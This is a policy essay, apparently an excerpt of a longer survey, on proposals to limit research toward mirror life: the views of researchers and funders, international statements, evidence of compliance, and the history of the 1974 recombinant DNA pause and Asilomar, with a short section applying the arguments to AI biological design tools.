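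Some people will break any set of rules. With other dangerous technologies, several layers of policy can limit the damage a violator does, but the RAND scientist argues that a failure with mirror life could end the world. People who want that outcome cannot do the long and expensive foundational research by themselves. They need legitimate laboratories to do it first, so the scientist's way to stop them is for those laboratories "to not do their work for them".

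Even if laboratories allowed past a checkpoint by a review panel were careful and followed every rule, they would normally publish their results, which would help someone who intended to ignore the rules get closer to making a mirror organism. The RAND scientist therefore wants a firebreak, a gap between permitted research and a mirror organism so wide that outsiders could not cross it alone. The reply concedes that this might sacrifice useful applications to a degree that would look excessive for any other hazard.

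This is a strong argument because it relies on restraint only from people who have reasons to show it, and nobody has to find or deter the attacker. It also exposes an imbalance in the checkpoint scheme, because a panel can later reverse a decision to wait but cannot recall what laboratories publish after it lets them proceed. Sebastian Oehm, whose company works on mirror proteins, also wants a safety margin. He told BBC Science Focus that "you don't want to draw the line just before the final bad outcome", because even crossing it slightly would then leave the world at risk.

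But the RAND scientist does not say how wide the gap should be, which leaves chemists with much the same uncertainty that Evans and colleagues complained of. The necessary width also changes over time. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers concluded in March 2026 that continued progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, and so increase "the range of actors who might attempt" it. A gap that is wide enough today would then have to extend into research that laboratories already do. It would also not stop a government that was willing to pay for the foundational research itself. According to Ireland, the scenarios RAND has used to test existing oversight include one in which global political tensions drive the development of a new biological weapon.

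Katarzyna Adamala wrote the other reply in Issues in Science and Technology. She writes that she had worked on one part of the mirror-cell problem and lacked the training to judge what a finished cell might do to ecosystems or human health. She heard about the danger early only because she also happened to do biosafety work. She thinks the case shows that scientific self-regulation works, since the researchers found the problem and stopped in time, but she adds that they were lucky and that "relying on luck should not be standard procedure". She wants scientists either to learn to spot such dangers or to have a colleague with the right expertise review their work from the start, and she thinks the process the five propose would help.

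The history supports her point about luck better than her point about self-regulation. The scientists stopped voluntarily, but people outside the mirror-cell project raised the alarm, and the project's own ethics strand had not led anyone to halt the work. Self-regulation of this kind depends on outsiders with the money and time to question the field.

### Ting Zhu's case for adaptive governance

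Ting Zhu's laboratory at Westlake University has been trying to build a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016. A ban on mirror ribosome research would end the project, so Zhu has more to lose than most participants in the debate, and more experience of how slowly the work goes. Writing in *Nature* in September 2025, Zhu agreed that a ban on creating anything that could endanger human health or the environment should be uncontroversial. The disagreement is over limits on basic research, which Zhu considers premature.

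Part of the case concerns the benefits that such limits would sacrifice. Chemists are already developing dozens of mirror molecules as possible treatments for cancer, infections and metabolic and inflammatory diseases. Mirror sugar could sweeten food without adding calories, mirror DNA could store information durably, and mirror enzymes might break down plastic for longer than natural ones. Zhu expects a mirror ribosome to greatly speed up drug discovery.

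Zhu also argues that if a danger as distant as mirror life justifies a moratorium on basic research, consistency would require similar precautions across biotechnology, chemistry, physics and computer science. Zhu compares an early ban to forbidding alternating current long before cities had electricity, or molecular cloning long before it gave patients insulin. Cloning is an awkward example, because scientists did pause some of that research in 1974 and it still led to insulin for patients. The comparison with electricity also assumes that people can correct a harm once they see it, and the scientists who issued the 2024 warning deny that this is true of mirror bacteria.

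Stephen Turner (2025), in *Mirror Life: Through the Looking Glass of Biology*, sides with Zhu and adds an argument from Alexander Titus, who writes about AI and biotechnology. Titus observes that worst-case thinking has repeatedly prompted calls to ban technologies, from recombinant DNA to genetically modified crops, that went on to bring benefits without the predicted disasters. This record is a fair reason to distrust alarm, but it doesn't show how much precautions helped prevent those disasters. It is also poor evidence about a technology that would cause harm in a different way.

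Zhu proposes adaptive governance instead of a moratorium, with regulators revising their risk assessments and rules as they learn more. The main checkpoint would come when scientists first assemble a self-replicating cell of ordinary handedness from natural building blocks. Nobody has done this, and a mirror version would be much harder, so Zhu expects governments would still have time to make rules afterward. In the meantime, chemists could learn more about mirror molecules and develop ways to detect and destroy them.

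Zhu's checkpoint would be easy to recognize, because scientists everywhere would hear about such a cell, and no current work on mirror molecules would have to stop. But Oehm says that a mirror organism would require both the ingredients (mirror molecules) and the recipe (a method for building a cell), and Zhu's checkpoint tracks only the recipe. Research on the ingredients would continue without a limit. If that research had gone well by the time such a cell was built, the time left for making rules could be much shorter than Zhu expects. Oehm told BBC Science Focus that "some of the key potential lines are being eroded right now", and that people should at least discuss them first.

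### A pledge, a rule about intent and a test of method

Zhu does support voluntary commitments. More than a dozen researchers, including Zhu, have come together to define ethical boundaries for synthetic biology. They commit to preventing the creation of molecules or biological entities, of either handedness, that could endanger human health or the environment. Zhu says they modelled the effort on the pledge by AI protein designers, which had 154 signatures when Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024) announced it.

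The new pledge is broader than the 2024 recommendation, since it also covers toxic molecules and dangerous organisms of ordinary handedness. It is also less definite, because Adamala and colleagues name what nobody should make, whereas signatories of the pledge have to judge whether a creation could be dangerous. A scientist who believed mirror bacteria were harmless could sign in good faith and still try to make one. The pledge has few signatories, but Zhu's laboratory is among those whose restraint matters most.

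Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience would start with his proposed moratorium on work explicitly aimed at mirror cells, and leave harder decisions about where to draw the line to a series of international conferences. He told Ireland he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not already adopted a moratorium, because he thinks the wording is "completely uncontroversial". He may be right, but partly because no known laboratory would have to stop any of its current work.

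A rule about intent also has a gap, since a researcher can state a different intention. It would have covered the NSF's 2019 award, but not a proposal to use the same chemistry to make drugs. Fady would prefer that nobody made mirror ribosomes, but could accept them for manufacturing if nobody ever put one into a living organism or synthetic cell. A promise not to do that wouldn't bind a stranger who copied the ribosome, so the RAND scientist's objection applies here too.

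According to Ireland, Fady's centre funds safety experiments only if they don't require anyone to develop a technology that would itself bring mirror life closer. A study of how immune cells react to existing mirror molecules can pass, but one that first required a mirror ribosome would fail, however good its purpose. This standard is sensible for research into the hazard, where scientists can often use substitutes. It would be too strict for all of mirror chemistry, because so much ordinary work in the field contributes something towards mirror life.

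Governments could also limit how much mirror DNA companies may make and sell. BBC Science Focus describes a version in which a few genes would remain legal but a whole genome, or a large part of one, would not. Suppliers could check whether an order was within the limit without guessing the buyer's motives, though any exact length chosen as the limit would be arbitrary.

### The National Academies workshop

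Speakers presented many of these positions at a National Academies workshop in Washington on 29 and 30 September 2025, days after a meeting in Manchester on the same questions. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit organisation that eleven of the 2024 authors advise, requested and paid for the workshop. The proceedings record individual speakers' opinions, not a consensus, so they are more useful for their arguments than as a measure of expert opinion.

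Alta Charo, an emerita professor of law and bioethics at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, argued from earlier disputes in biology that a moratorium needs criteria for ending it, and that without them it is a veiled call for prohibition. The 2024 article set no such criteria, though its authors might not object to the word "prohibition" for mirror organisms. The omission would matter more for precursor research, because a chemist could have to stop promising work indefinitely without knowing what would allow it to resume. Checkpoints only partly solve this, because Evans and colleagues explain what a review should weigh but not what result would allow research to continue.

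Charo also warned about careless definitions. In the 1990s, some legislators who wanted to prevent the birth of cloned babies wrote bans that also covered pure laboratory research. In the 1970s, some bans on fetal tissue research also covered embryos because their drafters defined a fetus as the product of conception. These cases support the fear that a ban on "mirror life" would stop work on medicines. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan made a similar point about influenza. He said that during the COVID-19 pandemic, people arguing publicly over "gain-of-function" research stopped distinguishing a few worrying experiments from the routine study of microbes.

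Charo drew another distinction that is less favorable to those who want to draw lines. She said moral outrage drove many of the bans on cloning, whereas objections to mirror life concern its consequences. A limit based on predicted consequences is easier to revise when the evidence changes, which is an advantage if the evidence is good. But it lacks the instinctive support that helps a moral boundary last.

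She suggested looking for natural obstacles before writing rules. In the 1990s people feared that parents would widely use genetic tests on embryos to choose frivolous traits, but the tests required IVF, which is expensive and unpleasant, so their use stayed limited. Expense and difficulty now restrain mirror biology too, but they are less reliable than a rule because nobody controls how quickly they shrink.

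Imperiale suggested asking, before any risky experiment, whether it will address a problem that clearly matters to humanity, whether a safer experiment could answer the same scientific question, and whether the researchers can do it safely and securely. Gerald Epstein of RAND replied that these questions were not sufficient "if the risk is credibly ending multicellular life on Earth". Imperiale agreed that no benefit could justify a risk that was clearly catastrophic and life-ending. The difference between "credibly" and "clearly" matters because, if a credible danger is enough to stop research, the case for the firebreak is almost complete, whereas if the danger has to be clear, the missing evidence about immunity and ecology counts in favour of letting precursor research continue.

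The closing session produced some unexpected agreement about the mirror ribosome. Andrew Ellington, who had compared the 2024 warning to banning the transistor, suggested that making one might be a red line. James Smith of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund called for unambiguous milestones at which work would stop so that people could weigh the evidence. But Romy Chakraborty thought it was too early to identify measures for reducing the risk, and Nicholas Adams, a co-chair, thought that natural barriers might limit progress towards a mirror organism anyway. The mirror ribosome is still probably the most promising candidate for a shared limit, since a prominent sceptic and two of the original signatories can all see it as a place to stop.

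Someone would have to monitor whether research crosses that line. Charo pointed out that international bodies have little power to enforce a moratorium, and described a network in which national regulators, science academies and professional societies would monitor work in their own countries and share concerns. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe has found that scientists and officials often start out thinking self-regulation may be enough. When RAND's researchers took them through scenarios of how it could fail, she told Ireland, many experts concluded that existing instruments were inadequate.

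### The same arguments and AI design tools

A badly placed line would cost much more for biological design tools than for mirror organisms, because the tools have so many beneficial uses.

Evans and colleagues think their framework could help with other dangerous technologies. For design tools, the requirement that crossing a limit be obvious counts against most limits on how capable a model may be, because capability rises gradually. It is better to draw the line at a definite act, such as releasing a model for anyone to download, which a developer could treat as a checkpoint. Training a model on hazardous biological data is also a definite act, although outsiders may not be able to tell whether a developer has done it.

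The RAND scientist justifies the firebreak's wide margin by treating mirror life as an exception, the one technology where layers of defence could not limit the harm. By that reasoning, most possible misuse of AI design tools calls for better defences, and a firebreak makes sense only around tools that could help to create something comparably hard to contain. Developers would have to recognise those tools in advance. The case for a firebreak may be stronger for such tools than for papers, because someone who downloads a design tool already has a working tool, whereas someone who reads a dangerous paper still has to understand and repeat the work.

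Adamala's lesson needs less adjustment to apply to AI-enabled design. A programmer who trains a model on protein data may know as little about epidemics as she knew about ecology, and a biosecurity specialist could join the team before the work starts. Fady's rule about intent is much harder to transfer, because a general design tool can serve many purposes and its developer cannot see how people use downloaded copies.

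Zhu's approach would let developers continue while regulators learned from evidence, which suits a field with so many useful applications. It depends on a long interval between the milestone that triggers a review and the danger. Zhu can argue that mirror biology has such an interval, since the estimates run to decades, but it is harder to assume one for AI, where, Zakaria told Ireland, "we're now playing catch-up".

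## What funders, governments and international bodies did after the warning

In the two years after the 2024 warning, United Nations advisers, the World Health Organization, several funders and a joint group of American and Chinese security experts argued against creating mirror organisms. Almost nothing they produced is binding. A few funders have refused to pay for such work, the British government has promised to examine the risk, and no country appears to have passed a law against making a mirror organism.

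### Statements

In February 2025, nearly 100 people signed an entreaty against creating mirror life at a meeting at Asilomar in California, where biologists had gathered 50 years earlier to discuss the safety of genetic engineering. The signatories accepted no penalty for ignoring it. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, report that this meeting and another at the Institut Pasteur in Paris won the support of hundreds more scientists, ethicists, security experts and policymakers. But the support they describe is for "appropriate governance and safeguards", which a chemist hoping to build a mirror ribosome could also endorse.

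UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee has recommended a precautionary moratorium. The committee advises UNESCO and its member states, so it can't impose one.

A brief from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board proposes that countries set up a permanent global forum dedicated to mirror organisms, which would define red lines and strengthen safety and monitoring long before anyone could make one. There is no sign yet of such a forum. The board's publications page dates the brief to 9 March 2026, about 15 months after the warning. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a training event run by a Geneva foundation that belongs to the board, puts it in 2025, but the publications page is the better evidence.

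WHO had published its questions and answers a month earlier, on 5 February 2026. There it warned that mirror life "could plausibly result in catastrophic harm", but it quoted the 2024 recommendation without making its own. It referred governments to its existing guidance on the responsible use of the life sciences, which covers how to review research, oversee funding and decide what to publish. That guidance is not binding, though it could help a health ministry that wanted to act.

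The firmest wording came from two non-governmental organisations, the American non-profit NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA). They had been holding Track II talks, which are unofficial discussions between experts from countries whose governments may find it hard to talk directly. Their *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026) calls for national and international frameworks against the risks of mirror life and reaffirms "the shared view that such organisms should never be created". The statement makes no exception for compelling new evidence of safety, as the 2024 warning had done.

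An agreement between Americans and Chinese matters because both countries have paid for research towards mirror life, and each might otherwise cite the other as a reason to continue. However, one official from each organisation signed the statement, and it commits neither government. Most of it also concerns terrorists and other non-state actors. Governments agree to keep a dangerous technology from terrorists much more readily than they accept limits on their own laboratories.

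Other public bodies have repeated the warning without adding to it. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Mirror Life Webinar* (2026) refers to a "growing global consensus" against research that supports creating mirror organisms, but it is a page advertising a recorded talk and sets no rule. In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved its Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of threats to humanity, to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. Mirror life was one of the reasons, according to SBS's *'Existential threat'*.

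These statements are not all independent of one another. David Relman helped start the working group behind the 2024 warning, co-wrote the Carnegie commentary and was one of the two speakers at the Canadian webinar. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund paid for the National Academies workshop. According to GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter on catastrophic biological risks, the fund also supported discussions in the first half of 2026 at a meeting of American immunologists, a forum of national ethics councils and a global health security conference in Kuala Lumpur. GESDA's account contrasts the mainstream public agencies that funded early mirror biology with the philanthropies behind the recent alarm, which it links to longtermism, the view that protecting the long-term future is a moral priority.

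An endorsement is weaker evidence when the endorsers heard the case mainly from its advocates. But none of this makes the warning wrong, since the people most likely to pay for meetings about a danger are those who think it is serious.

### Conditions on funding

In October 2025, Cuéllar and colleagues asked public and private funders to commit not to support research aimed at creating mirror bacteria. They wanted as many organisations as possible to join, especially the largest, so that a scientist refused by one funder could not simply go to another.

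The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, both private American organisations, have ruled out funding the creation of mirror life. Sloan's decision has some practical effect because the foundation supports basic research on how living systems might arise from non-living matter, and someone might once have proposed a mirror cell to such a programme. Renaissance has closer ties to the people who raised the alarm. It has received a grant for a biosecurity programme from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which convened the original working group.

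Private foundations, however, did not pay for the main early projects. American, Chinese and European agencies did, and a public refusal from them would do more than any number of refusals from private foundations. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund mentioned no such commitment when it listed selected milestones for the first half of 2026 in GCBR Organization Updates. The fund exists to promote these limits, so it would have had every reason to include one.

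UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, has addressed mirror life directly but in weaker terms. Its *Statement on research with potential misuse risk* lists work towards mirror organisms as an example of research that could be misused. The list also includes gene drives and self-replicating synthetic microbes of ordinary handedness, both of which have legitimate uses and active researchers. Being listed therefore marks a project for scrutiny but does not in itself rule it out.

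UKRI's *How BBSRC and MRC manage risks of research misuse* announced that the grant application form would include a new question from early 2026 to help applicants meet the funder's expectations. Anne Ferguson-Smith, who heads UKRI's biological research council, described the goal as "to facilitate progress, but to make sure it happens responsibly". The question should prompt honest scientists to consider misuse if they have not already done so. Katarzyna Adamala says she was in roughly that position before 2022. The question would be less effective against someone who described a mirror-cell project as drug research, because it relies on applicants to recognise and describe the risk in their own work.

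Britain had little mirror-life research to stop. The science minister said in a written parliamentary answer, *Molecular Biology*, that UKRI had "not funded research directly intending to develop mirror life" (Vallance, 2025).

The question was about spending by all public bodies, but the answer covered only UKRI. The word "directly" also leaves out precursor research. Vallance added that the government valued curiosity-driven work on molecules that differ only in their spatial arrangement, which include mirror molecules.

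### Government plans and the lack of a law

The British government has gone further than most in putting mirror life into an official plan. *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report published on 14 July, lists major advances in mirror biology as a longer-term risk that AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation could bring about. It warns that such technologies are developing faster than policy can adapt. According to the summary in GCBR Organization Updates, the government committed to working towards identifying and reducing the risks of mirror life, partly through international discussions.

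This is a promise to work on the problem, and it imposes no new duties on British laboratories. The government that made the promise has since left office. Its successor may well keep it, but could drop it without asking Parliament, which it would have to do to repeal a statute.

Elsewhere, legal limits remain proposals. In July 2026 BBC Science Focus described a ban on mirror-cell research through the Biological Weapons Convention and limits on the mirror DNA that companies may make and sell as under consideration. The convention would already cover a mirror bacterium that a state built as a weapon. But it allows work on biological agents for peaceful purposes, and a laboratory could say that using mirror bacteria to manufacture drugs was peaceful. A ban would require countries to agree that no peaceful purpose justifies a mirror organism, and they have not.

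General rules on laboratory safety and genetically modified organisms might still apply to some of the work. These rules usually cover how to contain an organism, but the scientists who issued the 2024 warning argued that nobody should make a mirror organism, even in a secure laboratory.

### Talks that have yet to produce recommendations

The most ambitious attempt to turn the warning into policy is an international group convened by the Carnegie Endowment, with the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund as its secretariat. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* lists four co-chairs. Margaret Hamburg is co-president of the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, and a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration. Wilmot James is a public health professor at Brown University and a former member of South Africa's parliament. Maria Leptin is president of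 the European Research Council, and Chenli Liu is president of the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

In mid-November 2026, the page still mentioned four co-chairs but listed only three, omitting Liu. The Carnegie Endowment gave no explanation, and the omission may be an editing error. Six of the 34 ordinary members work at institutions in mainland China, including one at Liu's institute. The other members include Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American side in nuclear arms negotiations with Russia, and Vaughn Cooper, who had tried and failed to refute the original warning.

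The group plans to recommend where to place limits and what governments, scientific institutions and international bodies should do. Its report had not appeared by mid-November. Leptin leads the European Research Council, one of Europe's most important funders of basic research, but the group's members serve as individuals, so her membership does not oblige the council to refuse any grants.

A meeting at the National University of Singapore has also been delayed. *Planetary Protection & Biosafety*, a December 2024 announcement of the original warning, listed events planned for 2025 in Paris, Manchester and Singapore. The Paris and Manchester meetings took place that year, but the Singapore meeting was still to come in July 2026, and no public account of its conclusions has appeared since.

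Arizona State University and the University of Nevada, Reno, hosted a meeting on mirror life that drew more than 125 people, with support from the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund and a grant from the US National Institutes of Health. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) reports that participants concentrated on how governance, safety and public dialogue might develop alongside the science, and did not debate whether such work should ever occur. That approach is sensible for mirror molecules, but for mirror organisms it assumes that the science will continue, which the scientists who issued the 2024 warning wanted to prevent.

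Paul-Enguerrand Fady complained that no major scientific body had adopted a moratorium, and that still appears to be true. UNESCO's committee recommended one, but it does not represent working scientists and cannot discipline them. Science academies and professional societies could at least threaten a member's standing. Some of the people who could persuade them are already in the Carnegie group, including Hamburg and Robbert Dijkgraaf of the International Science Council, which brings together scientific organisations worldwide. They may be waiting for the group's report. Scientists disagree about mirror ribosomes, but hardly anyone defends mirror organisms, so the delay is harder to understand for a moratorium on the organisms.

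### Evidence that scientists are keeping to the limit

No research group is known to be trying to create a mirror organism. Cuéllar and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that they did not know of any, and Ireland reports that the scientists who issued the 2024 warning do not believe anyone is actively pursuing mirror bacteria. These opinions come from people who know the field and its laboratories well, but who largely belong to one circle, and nobody has published a systematic search.

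In one sentence, WHO seems to contradict them, writing that scientists "have begun early work towards creating mirror bacteria", but it names no project or date. WHO may mean the publicly funded projects of the 2010s, or laboratories that make mirror enzymes for other reasons. If it means these laboratories, whether they are breaking the limit depends on how much precursor research the limit covers, which scientists have not settled.

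An ordinary academic project to build a mirror bacterium would probably become public. The American mirror-cell project of 2019 was easy to find because the National Science Foundation published the award and the university issued a press release. Academic scientists need grants, students and publications, and a mirror bacterium would need far more money than a typical laboratory can raise. Colleagues would notice a team hiring for such a project, and after the 2024 warning many of them would object.

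A government laboratory could work in secret, and a company need not publish its results. A scientist could also do much of the early work openly under another description. No international body is responsible for looking for such work, and no rule requires scientists who hear of it to report it. The absence of known projects is therefore good evidence that universities that publish their work have none, but weak evidence about everyone else.

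The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board warned that a mirror organism could escape public health agencies' current detection tools, but Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reported in November that scientists may now be able to detect mirror life. Early detection could save lives after an accident or attack, but it would do little to show who was keeping to the limit, because there would be nothing to detect until somebody had broken it.

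The limit has also not really been tested, because nobody can yet make a mirror organism. There is no evidence that any of the scientists who gave up their plans has resumed them. But two years without a known breach is weak evidence that the limit will last, since most experts think mirror organisms are ten to 30 years away. The real test will come when a well-funded laboratory could succeed within a few years and has something to gain by trying.

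Countries without such laboratories have a particular reason to worry about that period. At the Geneva event GESDA describes, a participant asked how the rest of the world could hold countries to account if only twelve had the resources for the research and those twelve agreed on the red lines. Two panellists, Gérard Escher of GESDA and Adam Day of the UN University, pointed to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals damaging the ozone layer, and to CERN, the shared European physics laboratory. They suggested that countries kept cooperating in both cases because they all benefited, and only partly because of formal enforcement.

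The ozone treaty is an encouraging example in one respect, since every country would benefit from a world without mirror bacteria, just as every country benefits from protecting the ozone layer. But compliance with the ozone treaty is easier to check, because the banned chemicals build up in the atmosphere, where scientists in any country can measure them. An experiment in a sealed laboratory leaves nothing comparable for outsiders to measure. A shared laboratory like CERN might make research more open, but it is an odd model when the aim is to prevent the research.

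### Prevention and later control

The best argument for acting despite these gaps comes from a comparison with nuclear weapons. In January 1946, six countries proposed a United Nations commission on atomic energy. Cuéllar and colleagues argue that this was already too late, because the United States had used the bomb and many other countries did not want to give up the option of building one. Decades of negotiation then produced the Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, which slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but did not stop it.

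They see two reasons why mirror bacteria could be different. Nobody has made them, so no country would have to give up anything it has. Mirror bacteria also seem to offer no benefit comparable to the strategic advantage that nuclear weapons gave their owners, or to the large excavations that some people in the early nuclear age hoped to carry out with nuclear explosives. A country that gives up mirror bacteria today therefore loses very little, and a ban would face less opposition now than after companies or armies came to depend on them. Day made a similar point in Geneva when he said that technologies often attract serious regulation only after markets have adopted them.

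Cuéllar and colleagues propose starting with voluntary promises from scientists and funders and an international code of conduct. They do not expect promises to be enough, and would use these steps to prepare for stronger action by governments. They also want ethicists, industry and civil society to help set the limits on research, because some scientists have an interest in protecting their own work even if it would make mirror bacteria easier to create.

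The argument is convincing for mirror organisms themselves but less so for the research that leads to them. Cuéllar and colleagues say we would lose little by acting, which is true of promising not to build mirror organisms, since nobody is building them. But a limit set early enough in the research to be safe might stop Ting Zhu's work on the mirror ribosome, and Zhu and the companies that hope for new drugs would not consider that a small loss.

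The comparison with nuclear weapons also leaves out that a ban on mirror organisms would be harder to verify than a nuclear treaty, though easier to agree on. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to produce and which inspectors can count, while mirror biology uses chemicals and equipment with many ordinary purposes.

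## The recombinant DNA pause of 1974 and the Asilomar conference

The pause in recombinant DNA research that began in July 1974 is the most commonly cited example of scientists restraining themselves. Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources, often different species. They usually put it into a bacterium, which copies it and may also make the protein that an added gene encodes. The pause ended after seven months with a conference at Asilomar. Biologists marking the conference's fiftieth anniversary there signed the 2025 entreaty against mirror life.

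### From one experiment to federal rules

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning an experiment that would put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters, and nobody could be sure it was harmless to people. Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan on a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and one of her instructors, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted colleagues and put off that part of the work, though his decision bound nobody else.

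The question came up again in June 1973, when Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, told a conference how an enzyme could help splice DNA from different sources. According to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), someone called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and the academy turned to Berg. In April 1974, Berg met six colleagues for a day in Massachusetts. One of them, Norton Zinder, said that if they "had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do these experiments.

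In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment. One type could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself. The eleven signatories asked colleagues only to think carefully before working with other animal DNA. They admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. The deferral would last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to keep the DNA from spreading. The signatories also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to draw up guidelines and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

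At least one scientist, Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama, gave up work already under way. He pledged to stop experiments of the first type and sent colleagues hundreds of copies of a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter limits. Others were irritated, including the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson, who wished that the Americans had made their case "less pompously".

About 150 people from 13 countries, nearly all of them scientists, met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. On the second day James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, called for an end to the pause. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, immediately asked him what had changed in six months. The British biologist Sydney Brenner promoted what became known as biological containment, the use of organisms too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The organisers spent the last night writing a statement. It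 allowed most work to resume under precautions that matched the estimated risk, but ruled out some experiments under even the strictest containment then available. When Berg called for a vote, only four or five people voted against it. They included Watson and another signatory of the letter, Stanley Cohen, who protested that he could not support a text whose final wording he had not seen.

Within a day, a new NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976, according to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice up to airlocks and protective clothing, and three levels of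 biological containment. The middle biological level required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Over five years, the limit went from one man's decision to a profession's pledge and then to a condition of funding.

### Why the pause held

The field was small. The 1974 letter mentions only "several groups" planning such work, and Berg knew the field well enough to settle the final guest list for Asilomar himself. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) notes that even most molecular biologists took no part in the debate. The scientists who had to hold back met regularly at conferences and competed for the same discoveries. They had to publish a full account of a discovery to get credit for it, so anyone who broke the pause would have had to hide the result or admit the breach.

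They also knew roughly how long they would have to wait, because the letter promised a meeting within months. The scientists with most to gain from the research were organising that meeting. Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a US bioethics commission, compares the pause to a motor race in which drivers hold their positions "for a few laps under the caution flag". He thinks they would have been much less willing to accept a permanent limit on their speed. Watson's impatience suggests that Cook-Deegan is right. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* reports that Watson came to regret supporting the moratorium and campaigned from 1975 against any law on the research.

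Scientists' wish to resume their experiments threatened the pause but also helped sustain it. Cook-Deegan writes that they complied at first because they were worried about the hazard, but soon understood that a breach could destroy public trust and put the whole field at risk. A scientist who broke the pause in 1974 might have gained a few months on rivals but provoked restrictions that lasted for years.

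NIH funding mattered more after the pause than during it. NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withdraw support from anyone who ignored its guidelines. But it had no such guidelines during the seven-month pause, so the threat of losing funding explains compliance with the later rules better than compliance with the original request. NIH issued the guidelines just as the pledge was losing support. The guidelines allowed for amendment, and NIH later relaxed them. Fredrickson, who directed NIH when it issued them, dates the first real relaxation to the end of 1978. In January 1980 NIH lowered the requirements for some experiments with a laboratory strain that about 80% of studies used, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

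### Known breaches

Cook-Deegan found no known violation of the voluntary pause, and the National Library of Medicine calls it "universally observed". He found two violations of the guidelines that replaced it.

The first breach happened at UCSF in early 1977, during a race to copy the gene for insulin. Two postdoctoral researchers used a new carrier for genes that the NIH committee had approved but the NIH director had not yet certified. They had apparently misunderstood the difference, which they had heard about secondhand by telephone. The laboratory learned of the mistake on 4 February. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi 2025) reports that the laboratory's scientists nevertheless kept working with the bacteria and showed that one sample contained the insulin gene. They destroyed the material in March and repeated the work with a certified carrier. In May the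 heads of the laboratory announced their success without mentioning the breach, which became public only when a *Science* reporter wrote about it in September.

Cook-Deegan counts this breach as inadvertent, which is a fair description of how it began but a generous one of the weeks after 4 February. The breach endangered nobody, because the uncertified carrier proved safer than the ones the rules allowed. But it shows how commercial and scientific competition can weaken compliance with a rule that everyone accepts, and how long a respected laboratory can keep a breach quiet.

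The second violation, in July 1980, was deliberate. Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. He resigned as head of his department, lost several grants, and for three years had to give reviewers of certain new proposals the investigators' report. The experiment broke the rules on research with patients more seriously than the rules on recombinant DNA. Still, NIH could punish Cline for work done abroad, a power nobody had under the 1974 pledge.

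Newspapers reported a third case, at Harvard, but investigators found only missing paperwork. The scientist involved, Charles Thomas, openly called the dangers "imaginary," yet colleagues agreed that he followed the rules. Although Thomas had sat on the NIH committee that developed the guidelines, his compliance is still better evidence of the rules' strength than compliance by people who feared the dangers.

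A less famous agreement from the same period was less successful. In the early 1970s Andrew Lewis, a virologist at NIH, persuaded the agency to share certain hybrid viruses only with researchers who signed a promise to take precautions. Fredrickson notes that a number of them broke the promise. It covered much the same community as the 1974 pause, so molecular biologists' good character alone cannot explain the pause's success.

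The record of the pause also covers only laboratories that worked openly. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar, and one told the final session that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. By then, Cobb writes, the Soviet Union had launched a secret programme to develop biological weapons with recombinant DNA. It is unclear whether anyone in that programme did any of the deferred experiments during the seven-month pause. If anyone did, the breach would be missing from the histories that describe the pause as universally observed.

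### What the critics say was missing

The conference's omission of biological warfare looks especially serious given the Soviet programme. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by calling recombinant DNA "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare" and then excluded the subject from discussion. A working group had drafted a call for a treaty against altering microbes for military purposes, but the organisers left it out of their statement. Baltimore explained that participants disagreed about whether such a ban would violate the freedom of inquiry. Berg's compromise, the sentence ruling out some experiments for the time being, did not mention weapons.

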